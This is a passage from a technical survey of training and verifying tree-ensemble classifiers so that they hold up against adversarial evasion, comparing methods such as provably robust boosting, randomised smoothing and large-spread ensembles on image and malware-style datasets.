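GROOT and the four-case method both worked well in forests and trained in under three seconds on the fraud data. TREANT reached 88% under attack on Ionosphere but took 48 minutes for only 351 samples, and it didn't finish within 48 hours on the three largest datasets.

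The four cases were far less effective in boosted trees, and the researchers could not explain why. One possible reason is that the split score leaves out the damage in earlier trees. On the three datasets not shown, regular ensembles often did about as well as robust ones after tuning, so tuning a regular model for robustness is worth trying before changing the training method.

The fraud results may exaggerate how fragile ordinary models are. The researchers chose each attack size to succeed on about 10% of the inputs a regular forest classified correctly. For the fraud data, that size was a shift of only 0.00015 of each feature's range. Yet the regular forest in the final comparison lost nearly all its accuracy at that size, so two forests trained on the same data can differ greatly in robustness.

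GROOT and four-case forests train quickly but took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, whereas TREANT's forests took up to 1,000 times longer to train than to verify. Tuning for robustness requires verifying every candidate model, so verification takes most of the computing time with the faster training methods.

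## Training the whole ensemble against worst-case inputs

A forest can be less robust than any of its trees. Suppose three trees vote on 100 malicious files, and robust splitting has left each tree with ten files that an attacker can push into a wrong leaf. If each tree shares five of those files with one of the other trees and the remaining five with the other, 15 files can lose two of their three votes. The forest then withstands the attack on 85 files, although each tree withstands it on 90.

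A detector can also be harder to flip than its individual trees. This is true of trees 1 and 2 in the example detector, because no file can reach the negative leaves of both together. The verdict depends on which leaves an attacker can reach together, which robust splits don't account for because they control each tree separately.

In boosting, robust split scores also leave out the damage that an attack does in earlier trees. Suppose the earlier trees give a file a score of 1.0, an attacker can lower that to 0.1, and the new tree's worst leaf for the file is −0.2. The trainer calculates a worst case of 0.8. If one change causes both drops, the true worst case is −0.1 and the file evades detection.

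Ideally, the trainer would choose the ensemble F that minimises

Σ over training files x of max over z in A(x) of loss(F(z), y).

Computing the maximum inside the sum is as hard as verification, and training requires it for every file in every round. Adversarial boosting replaces the maximum with the loss on evasions that an attack finds, which may be lower than the true maximum. Provably robust boosting uses an upper bound, or the exact value if every tree has a single split. Smoothing changes the detector to take a vote over noisy copies of each file, which makes the worst case easier to bound.

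### Boosting on fresh evasions

Kantchelian and colleagues needed a new evasion for every training input in every round, which was far too many to compute with their integer program, so they used a greedy L0-norm attack. Each step makes the one-feature change that moves the score furthest towards the wrong class.

Finding that change by trial and error is slow. An ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4 has up to 15,000 split thresholds, so there are about 15,000 changes to try. Scoring each change takes four comparisons in every tree, so one step on one input takes about 60 million comparisons.

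Their faster method, symbolic prediction, goes through each tree once. At every node it follows the input's own branch, and also the other branch if the input could get there by changing a single feature. It abandons a path as soon as the path requires a second changed feature. At each leaf it records which feature changed, the interval the new value must lie in, and how much the tree's output changed. It then adds up these records over all the trees and picks the feature and interval with the largest total. For the example file, which scores 2.1, the records are:

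| New value | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 0.45 | −1.8 | 0 | 0 | −1.8 |
| a > 0.55 | 0 | −1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| 0.45 < b ≤ 0.60 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| b > 0.60 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The attack first changes *a*, which leaves a score of 0.3. It then raises *b* above 0.60, and the score falls to −0.6. Two changes is the true minimum here, but the attack can miss evasions in which two changes lower the score only when made together.

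Kantchelian and colleagues' formulas show that symbolic prediction is faster than trial and error by a factor roughly proportional to the number of trees. This speedup is enough to make the training practical, but it is not the exponential improvement they claim.

They applied it to the boosted trees that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. In each round, the attack changed up to 28 pixels in each training image to make the current ensemble as wrong as possible. They chose 28, the number of pixels on the image's diagonal, because so few changes can't make a 2 look like a 6 to a person. They added the altered images, with their correct labels, to the originals and trained the next tree on both. Each round's altered images replaced those from the round before, so training used more than 11 million of them over 1,000 rounds but never more than 24,000 images at once.

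The hardened model needed trees of depth 6 rather than 4 to reach an acceptable error rate. Its test error was then 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the original. The difference is about one image in 1,990, and Kantchelian and colleagues tuned all their models on the test images, so the result suggests only that hardening did not reduce accuracy much on this task.

Against L0 attacks, the hardened model appeared to be the most robust in the comparison, ahead of the support vector machine. Against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, it was easier to evade than the original boosted trees. These losses are more certain than the L0 improvement because the hardened model's distances are only upper bounds. A better search could find shorter distances, which would shrink the L0 improvement and enlarge the losses.

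A likely explanation is that an L0 attacker can move a pixel across any split threshold, however distant. Training against this attacker pushes the trees to spread their evidence over many pixels, but not to keep split thresholds away from common pixel values, so small changes to many pixels can cross many thresholds at once. The stumps that Wang and colleagues tested had the opposite weakness. They were trained for L-infinity and often failed when a single feature changed. A malware detector hardened against a few added imports could likewise become more fragile to edits that shift hundreds of byte frequencies slightly, so developers need to verify it against both kinds of edit.

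Training on evasions is still in use for security classifiers. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes a simpler version that attacks the finished model, adds altered examples equal to 25% of the training set, and retrains once. The attack, Square Attack, is a random search guided by the model's scores. For XGBoost, retraining raised the paper's index of robustness to that attack from 0.184 to 0.340, but accuracy was still only 32% at a perturbation size of 0.167 and 7% at 0.3. The same kind of attack supplied the training examples and produced these figures, and a different attack could lower them further.

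### Minimising a bound on the worst case

In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein minimize an upper bound on the loss an attacker could cause. They use the exponential loss, which is exp(−score) for a malicious file and exp(score) for a benign one. The worst-case loss for a malicious file is therefore the loss at the lowest score the attacker can reach.

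For an ensemble of stumps and an L-infinity attacker, a verifier can find that lowest score exactly by treating each feature separately. This also simplifies training, because a new stump on one feature can't affect the lowest contribution of any other, and the trainer only has to recalculate that feature's lowest contribution. It finds the lowest value that the existing stumps can contribute on each side of the new split threshold, then chooses the two leaf values that minimise the total worst-case loss. The loss is a convex function of the leaf values, so a simple numerical search finds the best pair. The trainer repeats this for every feature and candidate threshold and adds the best stump. Each addition is optimal for the true worst case, but the finished ensemble may not be, because earlier stumps never change.

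For deeper trees, Andriushchenko and Hein use the bound that adds up the lowest reachable leaf of each tree. At a radius of 0.20, the example file shows how much the choice matters:

| Score used in the loss | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Score without an attack | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| Exact lowest score | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Sum of each tree's lowest leaf | −1.7 | 5.5 |

With the exponential loss, these numbers are also the file's weights when boosting grows the next tree. An ordinary trainer would give the example file little weight, while a trainer that uses the bound would give it about 45 times as much.

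For each file, the trainer stores the sum of the lowest leaf values from the trees so far, and adds the new tree's lowest leaf value to it. When it tests a split, it assigns each file that could land on either side to the side with the higher loss. A split in one branch can also raise the loss on files that normally go down another, so the trainer prunes each finished tree from the leaves upwards until adding it lowers the upper bound on the total training loss. For n training files, the running time grows as n² in the worst case, compared with n log n for XGBoost.

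The bound is loose for the example detector because that detector's safety depends on trees 1 and 2 never failing together. Minimising the bound during training discourages such arrangements, and the bound does become much tighter. For telling the digits 2 and 6 apart, the bound on error under attack was 100% for ordinary trees, while the exact error was 89.6%. After robust training, the bound was 4.1% and the exact error was 3.8%.

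The table gives results for trees of depth 4. Each cell shows the test error before and after an L-infinity attack. The second figure is computed exactly, so certified accuracy is 100% minus that figure. "Trained on evasions" is Andriushchenko and Hein's own version of adversarial boosting, which uses a short random search as the attack. "Four cases" is Hongge Chen and colleagues' method for scoring splits.

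| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary | Trained on evasions | Four cases | Trained on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7% → 81.0% | 0.0% → 27.0% | 0.7% → 13.1% | 0.7% → 6.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7% → 55.2% | 26.6% → 46.8% | 22.1% → 40.3% | 27.3% → 35.7% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 0.4% → 89.6% | 2.3% → 15.1% | 0.5% → 6.9% | 0.7% → 3.8% |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 1.7% → 99.8% | 5.5% → 14.1% | 3.1% → 13.2% | 3.6% → 8.0% |
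| Signs: 100 and roadworks | 0.031 | 0.9% → 6.0% | 1.0% → 8.4% | 1.5% → 9.7% | 2.6% → 4.7% |
| Signs: 30 and 70 | 0.031 | 14.2% → 31.4% | 16.2% → 26.7% | 11.5% → 28.8% | 13.8% → 20.9% |

Training on the bound gave the lowest error under attack on all six datasets and on the two others in the comparison. Training on evasions did much worse, perhaps partly because the attack ran for only ten steps per round. On the roadworks signs, training on evasions and the four-case method both left the model less robust than ordinary training did.

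This training also raises the error on unmodified inputs. That error roughly doubled on the shoes dataset, nearly tripled on the roadworks signs, and rose from 3.4% to 6.9% on the genetics dataset cod-rna. As with robust splits, this increase could be too large for a malware detector with a strict false-alarm limit.

The bound also makes testing fast. On all ten digits, checking 10,000 test images with it took 4.6 seconds and guaranteed an error of at most 15.8% at a radius of 0.3. Exact verification took 5.5 days and lowered the figure to 12.5%. The best provably robust neural network in the comparison had a guaranteed error of at most 8.05%.

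Trees of depth 4 were more robust than trees of depth 2 on all eight two-class datasets, but increasing the depth to 8 helped on only some of them. On the roadworks signs, it raised error under attack from 4.7% to 10.6%. For the model that classifies the ten digits, Andriushchenko and Hein allowed depths of up to 30 but required a minimum number of examples per leaf.

Validation selected robust models with only two stumps for breast cancer and one for diabetes. A detector with one stump uses only one feature, so an attacker who can set that feature freely can flip every classification. The L-infinity guarantee is still correct, but it does not cover that attacker.

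*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* also tested the stump version. Its median accuracy under attack stayed at 78% on payment fraud and 60% on the Microsoft infection data, and fell from 92% to 90% on Ionosphere. This was level with GROOT forests, the strongest of the fast methods, but training took 47 minutes on the fraud data and more than seven minutes on the Microsoft data, while GROOT took seconds. The Microsoft result is weak evidence of robustness because no method classified more than 60% of the unmodified inputs correctly.

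### Budgets shared between features

The same training method would work with separate limits on increases and decreases, because each feature still has its own interval. A budget shared between features is harder to handle. The sum of the lowest leaves is still a valid bound, but it is calculated as if the attacker could use the whole budget again in every tree.

*CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) uses shared budgets for a different purpose, algorithmic recourse. A rejected loan applicant wants to know which changes within a fixed budget would get the loan approved, and the lender wants a model under which such changes exist. CERBO tracks each applicant's remaining budget down a tree to identify exactly which of that tree's leaves are within budget. It then commits the applicant to one branch of the tree and considers only compatible leaves in later trees.

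A robust trainer could use CERBO's budget tracking to exclude leaves that can't be reached within the budget from each tree's worst case. It could not commit to one branch as CERBO does, because that proves at least one successful change exists, while a robustness certificate has to rule out all of them. On a malware detector, a successful change is an evasion, so CERBO's certifier would act as an attack. It takes milliseconds per input and works on XGBoost and LightGBM models, but failing to find an evasion would not prove that none exists.

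### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier that makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs an existing classifier on them, and returns the most common label. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so a clear majority is hard to overturn.

If the noise shifts each feature by a uniform random amount between −λ and λ, the guarantee is easy to derive. Moving the input by a total L1 distance of r changes the probability of any verdict by at most r/(2λ). If a share p of the noisy copies get the winning verdict, the majority therefore holds for every change smaller than

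R = 2λ(p − ½).

For L2, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Smoothing usually estimates p from about 100,000 noisy copies of each input, which is slow and leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, compute p exactly instead. They merge all the stumps that use the same feature into one step function. Since the noise on each feature is independent, so are the outputs of these functions. An algorithm can then compute the distribution of the total score by adding one feature at a time and storing the probability of each possible total so far. Horváth and colleagues round leaf values to a grid of 100 steps to limit the number of totals.

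The example detector can be worked through by hand because each of its trees uses only one feature. With λ = 0.25, the noisy entropy of the example file lies between 0.25 and 0.75. With probability 0.2 it falls in the middle band, where trees 1 and 2 add up to 1.6, and with probability 0.8 it falls outside that band, where they add up to −0.2. The noisy import count gives +0.5, +0.3 or −0.4, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

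| Total score | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| 1.9 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| −0.6 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |

The detector flags 92% of the noisy copies, so the certified L1 radius is 2 × 0.25 × 0.42 = 0.21.

This certificate applies to the smoothed detector, whose verdicts can differ from the original's. A file at (0.50, 0.70) scores 1.2, so the original detector flags it. But 56% of its noisy copies score −0.6, so the smoothed detector classifies it as benign. A vendor who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed version.

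Categorical features need no noise. For each one, the verifier finds how far the score could drop if the attacker chose the worst category. It adds up the largest drops, one for each feature the attacker may change, and lowers every total in the distribution by that sum. Suppose a fourth tree in the example splits on file type, adding 0.2 for this file's type and −0.2 for another. With the type fixed, 92% of noisy copies score above 0. If the attacker can also change the type, every total falls by 0.4, the share drops to 68%, and the certified L1 radius shrinks from 0.21 to 0.09. This joint certificate covers one changed category together with any numerical changes within that radius.

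Stumps trained in the ordinary way can fail badly under noise. On breast cancer data, an ensemble of them classified only 26.3% of test inputs correctly after smoothing. Horváth and colleagues therefore train each stump on the noise distribution, counting a file partly on the left of the split and partly on the right according to where its noisy copies fall. They also developed two boosting methods that give more weight to files for which the current ensemble's predictions can't be certified.

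The table compares their boosted stumps with those of Wang and colleagues, the previous best for these norms. Each cell shows accuracy without an attack, then certified accuracy at the stated radius.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Wang and colleagues | Smoothed stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | L1, 1.0 | 98.5% → 64.2% | 100% → 83.9% |
| Sandals and sneakers | L1, 0.5 | 87.6% → 67.8% | 87.2% → 84.2% |
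| Digits 2 and 6 | L1, 1.0 | 92.3% → 66.5% | 96.6% → 94.1% |
| Sandals and sneakers | L2, 0.4 | 75.5% → 51.5% | 91.0% → 84.5% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | L2, 0.8 | 86.3% → 23.0% | 96.3% → 89.6% |

The breast cancer figures come from one small test set. When Horváth and colleagues repeated the L1 experiment on five different splits of the data, using stumps without boosting, certified accuracy averaged 72.8% rather than 81.0%.

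Smoothed stumps were less accurate than ordinary stumps only on the shoes, where accuracy fell from 95.0% to 87.2% for L1 and 91.0% for L2. Using stumps at all reduces accuracy more than smoothing does. On the digits 2 and 6, the smoothed stumps misclassified 3.4% of unmodified images in the L1 setting, while Andriushchenko and Hein's ordinary trees of depth 4 misclassified 0.4%.

Joint certificates, which cover changes to both numerical and categorical features, are weaker but assume a more realistic attacker. On census records with eight categorical and six numerical features, accuracy averaged over the two classes was 77.5% without an attack. Certified accuracy was 68.1% for an L2 radius of 0.5 on the numerical features, 53.9% if the attacker could also change one categorical feature, and 37.5% if they could change two. A model without the categorical features had a certified accuracy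 of only 42.4% at the same radius, so leaving out features because an attacker might change them can reduce robustness.

Certification took about 1.2 seconds for 2,000 images and more than 500 stumps. The more elaborate of the two boosting methods took 9 to 13 minutes to train on the image datasets.

With a large amount of noise (λ = 2 on pixels between 0 and 1), training put every split threshold below −1 or above 1.9, outside the range of real pixel values. Each stump therefore gives the same output for every image without noise, and the stumps can tell digits apart only when noise is added. The smoothed detector's certificates are still valid.

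An L1 or L2 certificate guarantees little against an attacker who can shift every feature. Moving each of EMBER's 2,351 features by 0.001 produces an L1 distance of 2.35, more than twice the largest radius in the table.

The method extends to deeper trees only if no two trees use the same feature, because trees that share a feature don't have independent outputs. Ordinary boosting tends to reuse the most informative features across trees, so this restriction rules out most existing malware detectors. Horváth and colleagues consider it unimportant in practice, citing evidence that tree ensembles are more sensitive than stumps to these attacks. But Andriushchenko and Hein found that, after robust training, trees of depth 4 had lower error than stumps under L-infinity attacks on seven of eight datasets.

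## Training ensembles that can be verified quickly

Robust training increases the number of files a verifier can certify, but exact verification can still take days. The alternative is to restrict which ensembles the trainer may build, so that exact verification takes a fraction of a second per file. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* introduced this approach for forests that take a majority vote, and Calzavara and colleagues later extended it to boosted trees.

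### Keeping split thresholds apart

A general verifier has to track conflicts between trees, such as the one between trees 1 and 2 of the example detector. These conflicts disappear if the attacker can never use the same feature against two trees. An ensemble is large-spread for a budget k if, whenever two different trees split on the same feature, their thresholds are more than 2k apart. If a file's value is within k of one tree's threshold, the attacker can push it across. All other trees' thresholds on that feature are more than 2k from this one, and therefore more than k from the file's value, so the attacker can't push the value across them. An attack on one tree therefore leaves the file's path through every other tree unchanged, and the attacker can combine attacks on several trees by making all the changes.

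The condition doesn't limit how close together thresholds can be within a single tree, because the verifier measures the distance to each of the tree's leaves anyway.

Trees 1 and 2 of the example detector split *a* at 0.45 and 0.55, which are 0.10 apart, so the detector is large-spread only for budgets below 0.05. Tree 3 doesn't affect this limit, since no other tree uses *b*. With a budget of 0.04, a file at a = 0.47 can cross 0.45 but not 0.55. With a budget of 0.06, a file at a = 0.50 can cross either threshold but not both at once, so the conflict returns.

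An L0 attacker can set a changed feature to any value, so no gap between thresholds is wide enough. For L0, a large-spread ensemble is therefore one in which no two trees share a feature.

Attacks on different trees change different features, so the size of a combined attack can be computed from the sizes of the separate attacks. For L0 and L1, it is their sum. For L-infinity, it is the largest of them, and for L2, it is the square root of the sum of their squares. The verifier therefore needs only the size of each attack and can ignore which features changed.

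### Verifying a majority vote

The verifier for voting forests is called CARVE. For a correctly classified file and an odd number of trees m, it works as follows:

1. In each tree, find the nearest leaf that votes for the wrong class. Ignore the tree if that leaf is farther away than the budget.
2. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees remain, certify the file, because the attacker can't win a majority.
3. Otherwise, take the (m + 1)/2 smallest distances and combine them according to the norm.
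4. Certify the file if the result exceeds the budget. If it doesn't, an evasion exists.

Suppose a forest has three trees, and flipping their votes takes L1 changes of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08. The attacker must flip two votes, and the two smallest changes add up to 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08. The file is therefore safe at a budget of 0.07 but not at 0.10, provided the forest is large-spread for those budgets.

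CARVE searches a tree by keeping a single box for the current path and updating it at each split. Each split changes only one feature's interval, so updating the distance takes a small, constant amount of work regardless of the number of features. The running time is proportional to the number of nodes, plus m log m for sorting the distances.

### Verifying boosted trees

For each leaf of a boosted ensemble, the verifier needs the change required to reach it and the amount by which the leaf lowers the score. Calzavara and colleagues call this reduction the adversarial gain.

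For L-infinity attacks, reaching a leaf in one tree doesn't use up any of the budget for the others. The verifier CARVE-GBM therefore picks the reachable leaf with the largest gain in each tree and adds up the gains. If the file's score minus this total is above the decision threshold, the file's classification is robust. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

With a budget of 0.04, a file at (0.47, 0.42) in the example detector can reach the negative leaf of tree 1 and the middle leaf of tree 3. These changes reduce the score by 1.8 and 0.2, so it can fall from 2.1 to 0.1. The file is certified because the score stays positive.

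This is the same calculation as the simplest bound for ordinary ensembles, which adds up the lowest reachable leaf value of each tree. That bound is exact on a large-spread ensemble, so the advantage for L-infinity comes from the model. A bounding verifier that starts with this sum would also get the exact answer.

For L0 and L1, the trees compete for a shared budget. This gives the attacker a knapsack problem like the one for stumps, except that the attacker can choose at most one leaf from each tree. Suppose a file scores 1.4 and is flagged if its score is above 0. Three trees that share no features offer the attacker these leaves:

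| Tree | Features to change | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 |
| First | 2 | 0.7 |
| Second | 1 | 0.6 |
| Third | 2 | 1.0 |

CARVE-GBM adds one tree at a time and stores the largest possible drop for each budget. For each new tree, it compares leaving the tree alone with spending part of the budget on one of its leaves and the rest on earlier trees:

| Trees considered | Budget 0 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
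|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| First and second | 0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| All three | 0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The last entry comes from allocating two changes to the third tree, which lowers the score by 1.0, and one to the second, which lowers it by 0.6. The score falls to −0.2, so three changes are enough to evade detection. Two changes can lower the score only to 0.3, so the file is certified at a budget of 2.

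Choosing the leaves that need the fewest changes first, as in a majority vote, would miss this evasion. It would use one change on the first tree and one on the second, for a drop of 1.1, and the third change would not be enough to reach the third tree's leaf.

For L1, CARVE-GBM converts distances to whole numbers, so 0.05 becomes 5 when the unit is one hundredth. Each extra decimal place makes the table ten times as wide. For L2, it uses squared distances, which need more decimal places. Using fewer decimal places is still safe if the verifier rounds distances down and the budget up.

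### Why a shared budget can still be hard

The width of the table is a real obstacle. Calzavara and colleagues prove that verifying large-spread boosted ensembles is NP-hard for L1. They show that a fast method would also solve the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given target.

In the proof, each number s has its own tree, with one split on a feature that no other tree uses. The signs are set so that a positive score means malicious. The malicious file starts with a score of G and evades detection if its score falls to 0 or less. Crossing the split in the tree for s lowers the score by s and requires an L1 change of just over s − 1/(m + 1), where m is the length of the list. The attacker's L1 budget is G.

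For example, the numbers 3, 5 and 6 give splits that take changes of about 2.75, 4.75 and 5.75 to cross. If the target is 8, the attacker can cross the first two with a total change of about 7.5, which lowers the score by exactly 8. If the target is 7, that total change is too large, and crossing only the third split lowers the score by 6, which is not enough.

In general, an evasion needs whole numbers that add up to at least G, but the budget keeps their sum below G + 1, so the sum must be exactly G. An evasion therefore exists only if the subset-sum problem has a solution. Conversely, any solution gives an evasion, because the small discount on each split leaves room to cross the thresholds.

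Calzavara and colleagues also state the theorem for L0, but that part of the proof doesn't work. It represents each number s by a chain of s features, all of which the attacker must change. A number with only ten digits would need a chain of billions of nodes, so the conversion doesn't take polynomial time.

L0 verification of these ensembles takes polynomial time. An attacker gains nothing by changing more features than the ensemble uses, so the table needs at most one column per node in the ensemble, plus one for a budget of 0. An analyst can therefore expect fast, exact answers when the budget limits the number of changed features, but a finely graded L1 budget or a weighted cost can still make verification slow.

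### Shifting the thresholds of a random forest

It is hard to get a large-spread forest by training many trees and keeping a compatible set. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* proves that deciding whether a forest contains a compatible set of a given size is NP-hard. In the paper's preliminary experiments, any two trees in an ordinary forest also broke the large-spread condition. Trees tend to reuse the most informative features, often with the same thresholds.

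The training tool, LSE, therefore moves thresholds as well as discarding trees. To get m trees, it trains an ordinary forest two to six times as large and starts with one tree chosen at random. It then repeatedly picks the tree that conflicts with the selected ones on the fewest features. Wherever two thresholds are too close, LSE moves the lower one down and the higher one up by a random amount, typically between half and one and a half times the budget. These moves can create new conflicts, so LSE repeats them for up to 100 or 500 rounds. If conflicts remain, it discards the new tree and tries another.

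Training fails if LSE runs out of trees before it has m compatible ones. It can also succeed but produce a worse classifier, because the trainer chose the thresholds to separate the classes, and LSE then moves them without relabelling the leaves.

The example detector shows how this can go wrong. For a budget of 0.20, the thresholds on *a* have to be more than 0.40 apart. Moving each by 0.16 puts them at 0.29 and 0.71. The example file becomes much harder to disguise, since its lowest score within the budget rises from 0.1 to 1.9. But the detector now flags every file with *a* above 0.29 and up to 0.71, whatever its import count. A benign file at (0.35, 0.70), which used to score −0.6, now scores 1.2 and is wrongly flagged.

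Partitioning the features makes training less likely to fail. LSE divides the features into groups, trains a smaller large-spread forest on each group, and merges the forests. Trees from different groups can't conflict because they share no features, but no tree can learn a pattern that involves features from different groups.

In the experiments, a single group gave the best results in more than half of the settings. Partitioning helped mainly with large forests and large budgets. With 101 trees and the largest budget, four groups worked best for handwritten digits and five for clothing images.

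Training time depends heavily on the size of the forest and the budget. At the largest budget, training on the digits took 28 seconds for 75 trees and 137 seconds for 101 trees. The longest run, on web spam, took about half an hour.

### Forbidding nearby thresholds in LightGBM

For boosted trees, Calzavara and colleagues enforce the condition during training. Their modified version of LightGBM records every threshold it uses. When it grows a later tree, it ignores any threshold within 2k of one already recorded for the same feature. Each new tree is trained under these restrictions, so it can correct earlier trees' errors.

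The first trees get the best thresholds, and later trees are limited to those that remain. If tree 1 splits *a* at 0.45 and the budget is 0.20, later trees can't split *a* anywhere from 0.05 to 0.85. They may be unable to use *a* at all, and if too few useful splits remain on any feature, training stops early.

A trainer can still isolate the entropy band from 0.45 to 0.55 by splitting at both values in the same tree. The restriction therefore favours deeper trees that contain all the important thresholds for a feature.

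The L0 version is the strictest because once a tree splits on a feature, no later tree can use it. A tree with 32 leaves has 31 splits, so if every split used a different pixel, 784 pixels would be enough for only 25 trees.

### Accuracy and robustness on images

Both papers report tests on the handwritten digits 2 and 6 from MNIST, and on T-shirts and dresses from Fashion-MNIST. The table shows results for voting forests of 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, then certified accuracy against an L-infinity attacker. A range means that SILVA, the general verifier used for the ordinary forests, could not decide some images within one second each.

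| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary forest | Large-spread forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.005 | 96% → 91% | 96% → 93% |
| Clothing | 0.010 | 96% → 79% | 94% → 91% |
| Clothing | 0.015 | 96% → 50–52% | 92% → 89% |
| Digits | 0.005 | 99% → 94% | 99% → 97% |
| Digits | 0.010 | 99% → 75–79% | 99% → 97% |
| Digits | 0.015 | 99% → 62–72% | 99% → 94% |

The large-spread forests were more robust in every row, even though LSE doesn't train for robustness directly. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* attributes this to the distance between thresholds, which makes it harder for one small change to affect several trees. However, accuracy on unmodified clothing images fell as the budget grew.

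Boosting removes most of that loss. Large-spread boosted ensembles with 101 trees of up to 64 leaves each kept an accuracy of 97% on the clothing images at all three radii. At a radius of 0.015, their accuracy was five percentage points higher than the voting forest's, but their certified accuracy was one point lower, at 88%.

Calzavara and colleagues also compared the best boosted models they could train with and without the restriction, selecting each by validation accuracy. The next table shows the results for the largest budget in each norm. A range again means that some images were left undecided, this time with a limit of ten seconds per image.

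| Dataset | Norm and budget | Ordinary boosted trees | Large-spread boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | L-infinity, 0.015 | 97% → 47–89% | 97% → 88% |
| Clothing | L0, 3 pixels | 97% → 86% | 96% → 85% |
| Clothing | L1, 0.15 | 97% → 72% | 96% → 66% |
| Digits | L-infinity, 0.03 | 99% → 75–95% | 99% → 97% |
| Digits | L0, 3 pixels | 99% → 23–65% | 99% → 96% |
| Digits | L1, 0.15 | 99% → 80–88% | 99% → 84% |

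Robustness improves most clearly for digits under L0 attacks, where the two models differ by at least 31 percentage points (96% versus 65%). This is probably because changing one pixel can affect only one tree in the large-spread model but many in an ordinary one.

On the clothing images, the large-spread models were slightly less robust than the ordinary model against three changed pixels and clearly less robust against the L1 attacker. For L-infinity, the ordinary model's range is too wide to tell which was more robust. Calzavara and colleagues say the large-spread models did worse where the best large-spread model was much smaller than the ordinary one. They suggest choosing between candidate models by certified accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy, which is practical when verification takes seconds.

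### Time and memory

The hardest test for the voting forests used images of digits and a radius of 0.015. SILVA verified the ordinary forest and CARVE verified the large-spread forest, with limits of 60 seconds and 64 gigabytes of memory per image.

| Verifier | Total time | Peak memory | Undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SILVA | 14,448 seconds | 64 GB | 190 |
| CARVE | 129 seconds | 0.03 GB | 0 |

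Raising SILVA's time limit from three to ten minutes per image settled none of the images that were still undecided.

For boosted trees, Calzavara and colleagues trained an ordinary model of the same size as each large-spread model, then timed verification on 500 images. As the general verifier, they used SILVA for L-infinity and an integer program for L0 and L1.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | General verifier | CARVE-GBM |
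|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | L-infinity, 0.005 | 172 s | 12 s |
| Clothing | L-infinity, 0.015 | 3,448 s | 4 s |
| Clothing | L0, 1 to 3 pixels | 23 s | 1 s |
| Clothing | L1, 0.05 | 74 s | 8 s |
| Digits | L-infinity, 0.01 | 1 s | 13 s |
| Digits | L-infinity, 0.03 | 3 s | 3 s |
| Digits | L0, 1 to 3 pixels | 23 s | 1 s |
| Digits | L1, 0.05 | 157 s | 8 s |

The speedup ranged from none to more than 800 times. SILVA was faster on the digits at the smallest radius, and Calzavara and colleagues could not explain why that model was so easy to verify. The integer program took 23 seconds for 500 images, which is also fast enough for most purposes. On models this small, the main benefit of the restriction is a guarantee that no image will take unexpectedly long to verify.

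CARVE-GBM's speed advantage grows with the size of the model. A separate test on the clothing images used ensembles of up to 125 trees, with up to 32 leaves each. CARVE-GBM was always at least about ten times faster than the general verifiers, and more than 400 times faster on the largest ensembles, even though the general verifiers were limited to 30 seconds per image.

In all these comparisons, each verifier runs on a different model, so they don't show how SILVA would perform on a large-spread ensemble, where it might also be fast.

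Training fewer trees is a simpler way to reduce verification time. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* found that once an ensemble had enough trees, adding more had little or no effect on its estimated robustness. A developer could therefore check whether a smaller ordinary ensemble is accurate enough before restricting the thresholds.

### How the cost grows with the budget

The main objection to the large-spread condition is that it leaves less room for useful splits as the budget grows. For a feature scaled from 0 to 1, simple arithmetic gives the largest number of different trees that can split on it:

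| L-infinity budget | Trees that can share a feature |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100 |
| 0.015 | 34 |
| 0.03 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 2 |

The image experiments only tested radii up to 0.03, where up to 17 trees can still split on the same pixel. Andriushchenko and Hein's robust trees reached a certified accuracy of 96.2% on the digits 2 and 6 at a radius of 0.3, ten times as large. Large-spread ensembles are accurate at small radii, but that doesn't show they could match this result.

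Images may also be an easy case because they have hundreds of pixels and neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a trainer that can't reuse one pixel can often use another. With 101 voting trees and the largest budgets tested, accuracy fell from 94% to 85% on web spam and from 98% to 88% on the malware dataset REWEMA. Boosting recovered most of the loss on web spam, but the boosted-tree experiments didn't include REWEMA.

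The published accuracies are also rounded to whole percentages, which could hide a loss of accuracy that matters for malware detection. Two models at 99%, for example, could have error rates of 0.6% and 1.4%. If a detector must flag fewer than 0.1% of benign files, models need to be compared at that false-alarm rate, which neither paper does.

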